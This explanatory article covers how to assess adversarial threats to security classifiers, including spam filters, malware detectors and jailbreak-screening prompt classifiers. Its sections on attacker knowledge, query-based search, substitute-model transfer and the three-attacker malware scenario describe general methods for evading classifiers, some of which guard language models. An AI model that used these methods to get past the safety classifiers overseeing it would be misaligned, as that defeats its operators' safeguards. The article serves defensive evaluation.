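# Assessing the threat that adversaries pose to AI systems used for security

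## Why does test accuracy not measure a security classifier's security?

A security classifier is a trained model that labels an input as hostile or allowed. The most familiar kind is the spam filter, which diverts incoming email that looks like junk. Malware detectors classify files using features such as the instructions a program contains. A newer kind screens prompts to a large language model for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Fraud detectors and network intrusion detectors are also security classifiers. All of these systems face people who gain when the classifier errs, and a threat assessment estimates how much damage those people could do and what resources they would need.

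Developers build a security classifier by collecting examples, labelling each one hostile or harmless, and running a learning procedure that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as well as possible. They then test the model on labelled examples that they kept out of training. The model gives each input a score, which is higher the more the input resembles the hostile examples, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters, is a simple example. Each word contributes a number that reflects how much more often it occurs in spam than in ordinary mail, and the filter adds up the numbers. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If losing a good message is ten times as bad as letting a junk one through, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed ten to one.

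A classifier's detection rate is the share of hostile inputs it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both rates. Engineers plot one against the other in a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, where each point represents a possible threshold setting. Accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier gets right, so it doesn't distinguish missed hostile inputs from false alarms.

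### Rare attacks

If a network produces one million events a day and 10 of them are attacks, a classifier with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% will catch 9.9 of the attacks on an average day. It will also raise about 1,000 false alarms on the 999,990 harmless events. Someone then has to read about 1,010 alarms, of which roughly 1% are real. This classifier's accuracy is 99.9%. A program that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 99.999%, because it would be wrong only about the 10 attacks.

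The share of alarms that are real is the classifier's precision. With D for the detection rate, F for the false alarm rate and p for the base rate (the share of all events that are attacks), Bayes' theorem gives

precision = D·p / (D·p + F·(1 − p))

A laboratory test fixes D and F, but p belongs to the place where the classifier will work. Here is the same classifier at different base rates:

| Attacks per million events | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
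|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |

A test set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples corresponds to the top row.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a hypothetical installation with a few tens of workstations. It produced a million audit records and suffered two intrusions a day, each of which touched ten records. Even with perfect detection, a false alarm rate of 0.1% meant that only about 2% of alarms were real. For two thirds of them to be real, the false alarm rate had to fall to one in 100,000. At that rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70% lowered that share only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector,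 and he doubted that any detector could get them so low while still catching most intrusions. He acknowledged that the traffic figures were assumptions, but the conclusion depends only on attacks being rare.

False alarms also weaken security, because people stop reading them. Axelsson mentions lore that the time to get round an ordinary electronic alarm is during the day, when staff have grown used to it going off for nothing. If a classifier blocks inputs automatically, its false alarms affect users instead of staff. A prompt classifier with the figures above would block 1,000 harmless requests a day.

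The meaning of an error rate also depends on what counts as an event. In *Evaluation of Classifiers*, Cárdenas and Baras (2006) ask designers to state the unit of analysis along with the expected likelihood of an attack. If a classifier has a false alarm rate of 0.1% per message, and its errors on different messages are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 5% of harmless 50-message conversations.

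They propose replacing the ROC curve with the Bayesian ROC, or B-ROC, curve, because people cannot judge very small false alarm rates. False alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.5% nearly coincide on an ROC curve, but in the worked case they mean 1,000 and 5,000 wasted checks a day. The B-ROC curve still shows the detection rate on the vertical axis, but its horizontal axis shows one minus precision, which is the share of alarms that are false. It has a separate curve for each base rate that the operator thinks possible, and their example runs from one attack in ten events to one in ten million. Precision alone would not be enough, because a threshold so high that almost nothing triggers it can give excellent precision while catching almost no attacks.

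Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied an earlier form of this plot to a detector from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US defence research agency. About one event in 15,000 was an attack. At the best setting under one information-theoretic criterion, the detector caught 67% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.028%. By the formula above, about one alarm in seven was real at that setting.

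If a detector raises 100 false alarms for each real one, checking every alarm is worthwhile only if catching an attack saves more than about 100 times the cost of a wasted check. A government network that cannot tolerate a missed intrusion, and has the staff to check the alarms, may accept that ratio. Cárdenas and colleagues show that when checks are more expensive or attacks are rarer, the best threshold can be one at which the detector never raises an alarm, which amounts to not using it.

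### The attacker moves second

Even if attacks were common, test accuracy would still mislead, because test data come from the past. A result on past examples carries over to future ones if both come from the same distribution, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call the stationarity assumption. An attacker can violate this assumption at will by choosing inputs after the developer has settled on a classifier, often with some idea of what it looks for.

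*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) works out a spammer's best attack on a naive Bayes spam filter. If a message scores 4 and the threshold is 1, the spammer has to lower the score by 3. Each possible edit lowers the score by some amount and has a cost, in effort or in lost sales appeal. The best attack is the cheapest set of edits that lowers the score enough, and the spammer makes them only if they cost less than the message will earn by getting through. Test accuracy depends only on whether each test message falls on the correct side of the threshold, so it doesn't measure how much the spammer must lower a score or what the edits would cost. Two filters can therefore have the same accuracy on the same test set even if a single cheap edit gets a message past one of them, while getting past the other takes so much rewriting that the message loses its sales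 appeal.

Attackers' adaptation to a classifier differs from ordinary drift, which happens whether or not anyone deploys the classifier. Software changes and people write about new things, so any classifier slowly becomes less accurate, but developers can measure the pace of drift on recent data and retrain to keep up. Dalvi and colleagues point out that learning methods built for drift let the data change over time but don't let the change depend on the classifier, as it does in an attack. Last month's data show how attackers behaved towards last month's classifier, and are a poor guide to how they will respond to a better one. Cárdenas and Baras borrow a joke to make the point, "the Reuters-21578 data set never tried to evade your classifier", which refers to a standard collection of news stories for testing text classifiers.

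An attacker can change every number in the precision formula. Cárdenas and colleagues list the ways: attacking more or less often changes the base rate, disguising attacks lowers the detection rate, and sending harmless traffic that trips the detector raises the false alarm rate. They then put bounds on how far each could move. If, in the worked case, half of all attacks carry a disguise that always works and decoys set off one extra alarm per thousand harmless events, the detection rate falls to 49.5% and false alarms double to about 2,000 a day. Precision drops from 1% to about 0.25%, even though the classifier and its score on the old test set stay the same.

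Evasion is disguising a hostile input so that a trained classifier lets it through. Poisoning is tampering with the training data so that the resulting classifier makes errors. Barreno and colleagues describe a poisoner who prepares for a spam campaign by sending innocent-looking messages that use the same vocabulary, hoping the filter will learn to treat those words as harmless. This can work only if the developer retrains the filter on those messages before the campaign begins. Poisoning can also teach a filter to block legitimate mail. Poisoning always requires a way into the training data, whereas anyone who can send the classifier an input, such as an email or a chat message, can attempt evasion. The discussion below concentrates on evasion.

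### Vulnerability, threat and risk

A successful evasion in a laboratory shows that a classifier has a weakness, which in security is called a vulnerability. For example, a prompt classifier trained almost entirely on English examples may miss hostile requests in another language, and that vulnerability exists whether or not anyone has noticed it.

A classifier's weakness in a particular language becomes a threat when someone is able and willing to exploit it. That person must speak the language, know or guess that the classifier is weak in it, and want something from the model that the classifier is meant to block. Barreno and colleagues define a threat model as a profile of attackers that covers their motivation and capabilities. Testing the classifier, however thoroughly, cannot determine either.

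Risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In the worked case, the classifier misses 1% of ten attacks a day, or one attack every ten days. If all ten attackers learn a disguise that never fails, it misses ten a day. The expected harm rises a hundredfold, assuming each missed attack does the same damage as before. But an evasion that works every time carries little risk if nobody has a use for it, or if a later safeguard stops the attacks the classifier misses. Cárdenas and Baras make a similar point about detectors in wireless networks, where some misbehaviour is tolerable as long as the network as a whole keeps performing.

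### From spam filters to security testing

Many of the early cases came from spam filtering. Graham-Cumming, who had written the open-source learned filter POPFile, noted in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) that spammers seemed to be responding to learned filters by January 2003. That August, the programmer Paul Graham wrote in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that his own filter caught over 99.7% of spam and that the spammers' tricks were not working. He may well have been right about the tricks he had seen, but the 99.7% was measured only against those.

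At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, Yerazunis discussed how spam filters might exceed 99.9% accuracy (*The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, 2004), and Graham-Cumming explained how to beat a filter. According to the BBC account quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. He then used the copies that got through to train a second filter, which helped him find the best words to add. This method requires knowing which copies arrived, which Graham-Cumming could check in his own inbox but a spammer often cannot.

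In spam experiments published that August, Dalvi and colleagues found that a filter that anticipated the spammer's best reply could greatly outperform one that did not, though they assumed that each side knew everything relevant about the other. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier an unrealistic assumption and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. They found efficient methods for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and demonstrated them on real spam data.

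Dalvi and colleagues complained that the only way to fix a classifier was to rebuild it by hand, repeatedly, after attackers had already learned to evade it. By 2010, Barreno and colleagues were applying to learned classifiers the routine already used in the rest of computer security: identify the possible classes of attack, measure how well the system resists them, strengthen it, and repeat. Defenders can do all of this before a real attack, and Graham-Cumming informally carried out the first two steps when he sent himself 10,000 messages.

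## How is an attacker described?

Two people testing the same spam filter can reach opposite conclusions about its security if one can see the weight the filter gives each word and the other can only send it emails. Testers therefore state an attacker model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and how they will attack.

Early work classified attacks rather than attackers. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks by whether the attacker can influence the training data, whether the attack lets hostile inputs through or makes the system unusable, and whether the attacker targets particular inputs or any input. These three distinctions give eight classes of attack, which Barreno and colleagues illustrated with spam filters in 2010. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added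 the theft of private information and discussed in detail what limits an attacker's knowledge and control over data.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in 2014, combined these ideas into a model with four parts: goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. They assume a rational attacker, so that goal, knowledge and capability together determine the best strategy. Suppose the attacker starts with a hostile input x. Following Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, write θ for what the attacker knows about the classifier and Φ(x) for all the inputs that the attacker could turn x into. If A measures how well an input serves the attacker's goal, the best attack is

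x* = the x′ in Φ(x) with the highest A(x′, θ)

For a spammer, Φ(x) contains every rewrite of the message that would still sell the product, and a lower expected spam score gives a higher A. The spammer has to calculate A from θ. If θ is wrong, perhaps because the filter ignores words the spammer thinks it counts, the rewrite with the highest A may not lower the real score.

### What the attacker wants

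An attack on integrity gets hostile inputs past the classifier. An attack on availability stops the system from serving legitimate users, usually by causing false alarms. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a merchant who wants a classifier to block traffic to a competitor's web store. Availability attacks can also clear the way for hostile inputs. Huang and colleagues point out that people who lose enough legitimate mail to a spam filter are likely to switch it off, which lets the spam through. An attack on privacy extracts confidential information from the classifier's outputs. For instance, someone might query a biometric login system to reconstruct a particular user's fingerprint.

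Attackers' goals also range from targeted to indiscriminate. A criminal who mails out malware needs only some of it to get through, so the natural measure of success is the share of malicious files that the detector misses. A spy may need to run one program on one computer. A detection rate of 99% is a poor measure of the risk to the spy's victim, because it is an average over many files and the spy will keep reworking a single file to get it past the detector.

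### What the attacker knows

Biggio and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into five items: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the classifier's feedback. For a naive Bayes spam filter, these are the emails it learned from, the words it counts, the naive Bayes algorithm, the number attached to each word, and whatever a sender finds out after sending a message.

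An attacker can know one item completely and another hardly at all. Huang and colleagues studied poisoning attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter with public source code, so every attacker knew the algorithm, but their knowledge of the data varied. An attacker who knew only the victim's language could send emails containing every word in a dictionary of that language, so that the filter learned to associate ordinary words with spam. An attacker who knew which words are common in email could use a shorter list that worked at least as well. An attacker who could guess much of the wording of one expected email could make the filter block that email.

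An attacker can also work out some items from others. Someone who has the training data, the features and the algorithm can rerun the training to obtain the parameters, so a developer gains nothing by hiding only the parameters. Adding a secret random element to the training might prevent this, but Huang and colleagues knew of no strong guarantee that it would. They generally assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, on the principle that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy.

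At the other extreme, Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the system. Adding code that never executes may fool a malware detector that inspects files without running them, but it has no effect on one that only watches what a program does when it runs. An attacker who picks a useful change must therefore have some idea of the features the detector uses, and anyone who knows what a classifier is for can guess roughly what data its developers used.

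### Levels of access

Suppose a malware detector gives a program a score of 0.97 and blocks anything that scores 0.90 or more. The program's author knows 40 edits that leave it working, but each one slows it down, so the author can make at most three. Three of the 40 edits lower the score by 0.03 each, and the rest don't change it. The program gets through only if the author makes all three of those edits, which lowers its score to 0.88, but the author doesn't know which three they are.

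An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model and its parameters. The attacker can therefore calculate on their own computer how each edit to a program will affect the detector's output, and send the detector only the finished version.

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, so the difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what those outputs are. Suppose the attacker has 40 possible edits and must find the one combination of three that gets past the detector. If the detector returns its score, the attacker can try each edit separately and know after 40 queries which three to combine. If it returns only "blocked" or "allowed", every single edit and every pair is blocked, so trying them doesn't help the attacker find the right three. There are 9,880 ways to choose three edits from 40, and trying them in random order takes about 4,940 queries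 on average.

The example deliberately puts the attacker who sees only decisions at a disadvantage. An attacker who can make many small changes to an input can look for a point where the decision changes and test other inputs near it. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that even a message as plain as "Request denied" lets an attacker map which inputs a system accepts. An attacker who doesn't know the type of classifier could need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, whereas one who knows the algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes.

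"Grey-box" covers everything between white-box and black-box access, which makes it too broad to be useful. It could describe an attacker who knows the features but not the parameters, or one who has the parameters but not the training data. In the example, the first attacker needs thousands of queries and the second needs none. Usage is also inconsistent. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found that Shan and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data, while Hui and colleagues call much the same attacker "gray-box".

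Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box. Researchers should instead state, for each component of a system, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero, and whether the attacker can only read the component or also change it. They should also give the exact form of the output, such as a label alone, a label with its score, or the scores for all labels.

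### Substitute models

An attacker without white-box access to a classifier can build a similar one. The attacker collects examples like those the target probably learned from, labels them, sometimes by querying the target, and trains a substitute model on them. The attacker has white-box access to the substitute, so finding a way to evade it is comparatively easy. The attacker then tries the same evasion on the real target, and if it works there too, the attack has transferred. In an early example of a related method, Graham-Cumming trained his second spam filter on the results of his 10,000 test messages.

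In the example with 40 edits, a substitute might rank the three useful edits among its top six. The author would then have just 20 combinations of three to try, even if the detector returned only decisions. A query limit is therefore weak protection against someone with a good substitute.

Biggio and Roli separate attackers who lack the training data but know the features and the type of algorithm from those who must guess the algorithm as well. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, tried to measure how much each gap in knowledge hinders the attacker of an image classifier. They found knowledge too difficult to quantify precisely, so they ranked sources of information instead. One source ranks above another if the attacker can use it to efficiently calculate everything the lower one would provide. Parameters rank above scores, because anyone with the parameters can compute the scores, and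 scores rank above labels. Often two sources cannot be ranked, as with scores and the network's architecture, because neither can be derived from the other.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum then compared success rates from published attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best transferred attack on undefended classifiers used the target's own training data and succeeded 92.6% of the time, within 7.3 percentage points of the best white-box attack. A transferred attack that used other data succeeded only 47% of the time, but it was tested against a single custom model, and they treat that figure as unreliable. Against five defended classifiers, the better transferred attack succeeded between 22% and 52% of the time.

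These figures don't isolate the effect of each piece of knowledge. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, three transferred attacks with the same listed knowledge averaged 72%, 80% and 93%. They came from different papers, targeted different models and did not all allow the same changes to an image, so the differences could come from the set-up or from the effectiveness of the method. Most of the transferred attacks also used the target's training procedure without stating that as an assumption. The comparison does show that withholding the parameters may protect an undefended image classifier very little. The same may not hold for malware or spam, partly because attackers there cannot change inputs as freely.

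### What the attacker can change

Capability covers what the attacker can change and by how much, what the change must preserve, and how often the attacker can query the system. Huang and colleagues note that even a spammer, who controls an email's content, does not control features such as its exact arrival time or the information that mail servers add on the way.

They also distinguish two ways of limiting an attacker. A spammer can write anything but can send only a limited number of messages, so a tester should count messages. For a detector of unusual network traffic, each data point is the total traffic in a period of time, most of which comes from other people. An attacker who wants to mislead the detector can add some traffic to any period but cannot create a new period, so a tester should measure how much traffic the attacker adds. In their poisoning experiments on such a detector,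 an attacker who could observe one link and increased average traffic on the links by 10% raised the share of later attacks that went undetected from 3.67% to 28%.

For images, the limit on an attacker's changes is usually numerical. In a common test on CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 pixel colour values by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Any combination of changes within this limit produces a valid image, and a person would still recognise what it shows.

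An attacker can't change a program's features freely, because some combinations of feature values correspond to no working program. A malware detector might use 2,000 features, such as the size of each part of the file and the system functions that the program calls. The list of feature values is a point in feature space, while the file itself belongs to problem space. An attacker working in feature space may find that setting the value for an encryption function to zero gets ransomware past the detector. But ransomware has to encrypt files to hold them hostage, so the attacker would need to encrypt them some other way. That would take new code, which changes other features and may raise the detector's score again.

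Adding material is usually easier than removing it, which is why attacks on malware detectors often insert code that never runs. An attacker may also be able to make changes that a small numerical limit would forbid, such as doubling the file's size. A test in feature space can therefore overestimate attackers by allowing changes they could not make, and underestimate them by ruling out large changes they could easily make.

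An attacker who disguises an input to evade detection must preserve whatever the attack needs to achieve its goal. Spam must still persuade someone to buy. A jailbreak that gets past the prompt classifier still fails if its disguise keeps the language model from interpreting the request well enough to give the attacker a useful answer.

### Open, closed and invisible systems

An attacker's knowledge and capability depend on how the owner has deployed the classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system open if its source code is public. A closed system, such as Google Translate, is proprietary. Its users cannot inspect its code or components, but they can normally choose the input and see the output. The owner may restrict its use by charging a fee or limiting the number of queries.

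In an invisible system, ordinary users cannot readily tell what the classifier is doing. A company's network intrusion detector may send its alarms to an administrator, who looks at them the next day and perhaps blocks a computer. An intruder who loses access doesn't know whether the detector caused it, or which earlier actions it flagged. The feedback is late and mixes the classifier's output with other people's decisions. Most black-box attacks in research assume a prompt answer to every query, so they don't apply to an attacker in this position.

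The same system can belong to different categories for different people, and every system is open to its own developers. A webmail provider's spam filter is closed to the provider's customers, who can see which messages went to the junk folder, and invisible to a spammer without an account. The spammer can get much better feedback with very little effort by opening an account, and an attacker model that describes the filter only as a "black box" would leave out this difference.

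### Shared catalogues of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, so testers don't have to think of every possible attack themselves. The taxonomy is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common language. It covers evasion, poisoning, breaches of privacy and abuse, which broadly means turning an AI system to purposes its owner did not intend. According to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*, it includes generative models such as chatbots as well as predictive ones such as spam filters, and attacks at every stage from training to deployment. That range is useful for describing jailbreaks, where evading a prompt classifier is only a step towards misusing the language model behind it.

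MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a more practical catalogue called ATLAS. It groups techniques for attacking AI systems under tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate aims, and includes case studies. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gave 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0. The security vendor Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0 (November 2025). MITRE (2026) reported in May that it had moved to monthly releases, so any count soon goes out of date.

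ATLAS now grades techniques by maturity, meaning the level of evidence behind their use. "Feasible", for example, means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Users can filter by grade to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

Neither catalogue measures how well a particular classifier resists a particular attacker. The maturity grade comes closest, but it shows only that a technique has worked somewhere, not how often it would work against the classifier being tested or what it would cost. The catalogue grew from 66 techniques to 84, but attackers may have been no more capable in November than before. A tester can use the catalogues to find attacks missing from an attacker model, but still has to fill in the model for the system being tested.

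### Three attackers, one detector

Suppose a vendor sells the malware detector with the 0.90 threshold to businesses. The detector runs on employees' computers and checks each program file before the program starts. A set of decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the file's features) produces the score, which only the vendor can see. Users see "blocked" if the detector blocks a file and nothing otherwise. The vendor retrains the detector every month on files from its customers.

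A commodity criminal has bought ready-made ransomware and mails it to thousands of companies. A patient specialist has six months to get one spying program into one engineering firm, and has bought a copy of the detector. An insider, an engineer at the detector's vendor, wants to sell a way to evade it.

| | Commodity criminal | Patient specialist | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity, indiscriminate: infect any company | Integrity, targeted: one program at one firm | Integrity, indiscriminate: pass any program a buyer brings |
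| Training data | Knows only that it includes malware and ordinary software | Has a similar set from public collections | Has all of it |
| Features | Knows only that the detector checks files | Knows that it checks files without running them, and guesses many features | Has the full list |
| Algorithm | Unknown | Guesses decision trees | Known |
| Parameters | Unknown | Unknown, but has those of a substitute | Known |
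| Feedback | Some infected computers report back, days later | "Blocked" or nothing, at once | Exact scores |
| What may change | Whatever a bought disguising tool can alter | Anything in the file | Anything in the file, and the labels of training files |
| How much | The tool's few settings | Three edits before the program is too slow | Three edits to a file, and a few labels before colleagues notice |
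| Queries | About five mailings a week | Unlimited, on the specialist's own copy | Unlimited, but the vendor logs them |
| What must survive | Encryption and the ransom demand | Spying, unnoticed for months | The buyer's program, and the insider's anonymity |
| Strategy | Try the tool's settings and keep the one that brings most reports | Train a substitute, check its suggestions on the copy, send the program once | Calculate the edits from the parameters, or mislabel a training file |

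If all three attackers could use the same 40 edits, the insider would need no queries. With a substitute as good as the one described earlier, the specialist would need at most 20, none of which the vendor would see. At five mailings a week, the criminal could take up to 38 years to try all 9,880 combinations. This delay hardly matters to the criminal, who can make money from companies that don't use this detector.

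The most doubtful entry in the table is that the specialist doesn't know the parameters. The detector is a closed system, but the specialist's computer holds a copy, and six months may be long enough to extract the model. The specialist would then have white-box access. The vendor could prevent this by keeping the model on its own servers and allowing each customer 100 scans a day. A specialist with no substitute model would then need about 49 days on average to find the right three edits, but one with a good substitute would still finish on the first day.

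Unlike the other two attackers, the insider, an engineer at this vendor, can also mark a buyer's program as harmless before the monthly retraining, and then may not need to edit the program at all. A test that only modifies files would never find that attack. Huang and colleagues assumed attackers from outside, who can create only hostile examples, and left insiders who alter harmless ones to future work.

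## Why assess the worst case?

The vendor of the malware detector has to release a single version, which the criminal, the specialist and the insider will all attack. The specialist can buy a copy and study it for months before finishing their own program, so the vendor can't study that program in advance. Even if the vendor retrains the detector every month, it has to release each new version before attackers respond to it.

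One reason to assess the worst case is that attackers choose their attacks after the defender has committed to a classifier. The classifier's average performance against past attacks therefore doesn't limit what attackers can achieve. A detector that caught 99% of last year's malicious files could catch none once attackers find a disguise that always works.

Spammers made a change of this kind in 2006, when they began putting their text into attached images to get past filters that read only text. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes how filter designers responded by extracting the words with character recognition and blocking known images by their signatures. Spammers defeated both methods by adding random noise to the images, and researchers turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam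 later declined, possibly because of these classifiers, but images also took spammers more time and bandwidth. Biggio and colleagues concede that simulating attacks before release can't cover what designers don't know about the attacker, but they expect it to make new weaknesses harder to find.

Even a large random test can miss a rare failure that an attacker could find by searching for it. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

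### The minimax value

Cárdenas and Baras express the worst case as a single number, the minimax value. In slightly simplified notation, it is

r* = min over d in S of ( max over a in T of E[L(d, a)] )

S is the set of defences the defender could deploy, such as the possible threshold settings. T is the set of attackers who fit the stated attacker model. L(d, a) is the loss when defence d faces attacker a, for example one unit for each missed attack and each false alarm. E is the expected value, which averages over any randomness.

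For each defence, some attacker in T would cause the greatest expected loss. The smallest of these losses is r*, and the defence it belongs to is the one to deploy. Cárdenas and Baras call a defence secure if no attacker in T can raise its expected loss above r*.

The maximum is inside the minimum because the attacker chooses after seeing the defence. If the order were swapped, the defender would choose after seeing the attack, and the result could be much lower than r* but never higher. A developer who tunes a classifier on a fixed collection of attacks and then tests it on the same collection is in effect making this more optimistic calculation.

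A tester also has to decide how to combine results for different inputs. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguish three measures:

- Expected risk is the average loss on ordinary inputs, which a normal test estimates.
- Adversarial risk is the average loss after an attacker has replaced each input with the worst one nearby.
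- Worst-case risk is the loss on the single worst input.

Suppose a detector misses 10 of 1,000 unmodified malicious files, and attackers could disguise another 390 well enough to get through. The detection rate is 99% on the original files and 60% under attack. The 60% rate is a reasonable guide to the risk from mass mailings, but worst-case risk is the better measure of the threat from a spy, who needs to get only one program through.

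### An intrusion-detection game

Cárdenas and Baras work out r* for an operator who must decide which events in a network's logs to investigate. The detector has a detection rate of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.5. The attacker can't disguise an attack and controls only p, the share of events that are attacks, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Missing an attack and investigating a harmless event count as equally bad.

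An operator who ignores every alarm makes an error on every attack and on nothing else, so the chance of error is p. An operator who follows the alarms makes an error on half of the harmless events and a quarter of the attacks, so the chance of error is

0.5(1 − p) + 0.25p = 0.5 − 0.25p

The operator could also investigate everything, or investigate only the events that raise no alarm. Under each rule, the chance of error plotted against p is a straight line.

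| Operator's rule | Chance of error | p = 0 | p = 0.4 | p = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | p | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the alarms | 0.5 − 0.25p | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Do the opposite of the alarms | 0.5 + 0.25p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Investigate everything | 1 − p | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignore with probability 1/5, follow with probability 4/5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

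Following the alarms is the best single rule, with a worst case of 0.5. The operator can do better by choosing between two rules at random. If the operator ignores the alarms with probability w and follows them otherwise, the chance of error is

wp + (1 − w)(0.5 − 0.25p)

The terms containing p cancel when w = 0.25(1 − w), which gives w = 1/5. The chance of error is then 4/5 × 0.5 = 2/5 whatever proportion of attacks the attacker chooses, because with this mixture the operator misses 40% of attacks and investigates 40% of harmless events.

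No other mixture has a better worst case. If the attacker chooses p = 0.4, ignoring the alarms gives an error of 0.4, and so does following them, while the other two rules give 0.6. Any mixture of the four therefore averages at least 0.4, so r* = 2/5.

The attacker may know the probabilities 1/5 and 4/5, but must not be able to predict which rule the operator will use next. An attacker who could predict it would attack whenever the operator was about to ignore the alarms and stay away otherwise. The chance of error would then rise to 1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is worse than if the operator had followed every alarm.

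Securing this guarantee can lead to many more errors when attacks are rare. If only 10 events in a million are attacks, an operator who ignores every alarm is wrong 0.001% of the time, while one who uses the mixture is wrong 40% of the time. If the operator could be sure that attacks would never exceed 10% of events, T would contain only values of p up to 0.1. Ignoring every alarm would then be the best defence, and r* would fall to 0.1.

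The answer also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed attack is as bad as ten wasted investigations, the best mixed strategy is to investigate everything with probability 2/3 and follow the alarms with probability 1/3. Anyone who reports a minimax value therefore also has to report the assumed losses and the set of attackers.

### Attackers with aims of their own

If the operator always follows the alarms, an attacker causes the most errors by never attacking, because the operator then wastes time on false alarms in half of all events. A real intruder wants to get in, and one who attacked at every opportunity would get past the operator a quarter of the time, so the operator would make half as many errors.

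Cárdenas and Baras distinguish evaluation attacks, in which the attacker tries to maximise the defender's loss, from base system attacks, in which the attacker pursues a separate gain. Dalvi and colleagues describe an attacker of the second kind, a spammer who edits a message only if getting it through will earn more than the edits cost.

Modelling the attacker's own gain is more realistic, but it requires more assumptions. If the spammer is a competitor trying to discredit the filter, or behaves irrationally, the filter may do worse than the assessment predicted. The minimax value doesn't depend on the attacker's aims or rationality, because it is the greatest loss that any attacker in T can cause against the chosen defence.

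Worst-case assessments are pessimistic, so a defender may spend money preparing for attacks that nobody would profit from, especially if real attackers mostly use simple methods.

### What the idea owes to cryptography

Much of this reasoning comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put this as "The enemy knows the system being used." *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces how the idea became a general principle of computer security. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers and say that a tester should assume the attacker fully knows how a defence works.

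The principle does allow one secret, the key. In Cárdenas and Baras's example, two people share a key and use it to encrypt a message. The attacker knows the encryption method but not the key, sees the encrypted text, and knows that it contains one of two messages. The method is secure if no attacker with a reasonable amount of computing time can guess which message it is with a probability significantly better than 1/2. This definition covers every attacker with that knowledge and computing time, including one who uses a technique that nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers can also consider a larger class of attackers, such as those who also see the encrypted forms of other known messages, and ask whether the method is still secure.

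A classifier has no real equivalent of the key. Carlini and colleagues say that a legitimate secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A classifier's parameters meet neither condition well. Replacing them means retraining, and a new model trained on similar data may well have similar weaknesses, which is why attacks on substitute models often transfer. An attacker can also learn something about the parameters from the classifier's answers. Fresh randomness, such as the operator's random choice of rule, can meet both conditions.

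*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defence with a secret component that serves as a key. It assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and the training data and sees the classifier's outputs, but has no direct access to the secret. It does not address a white-box attacker, who would have that access.

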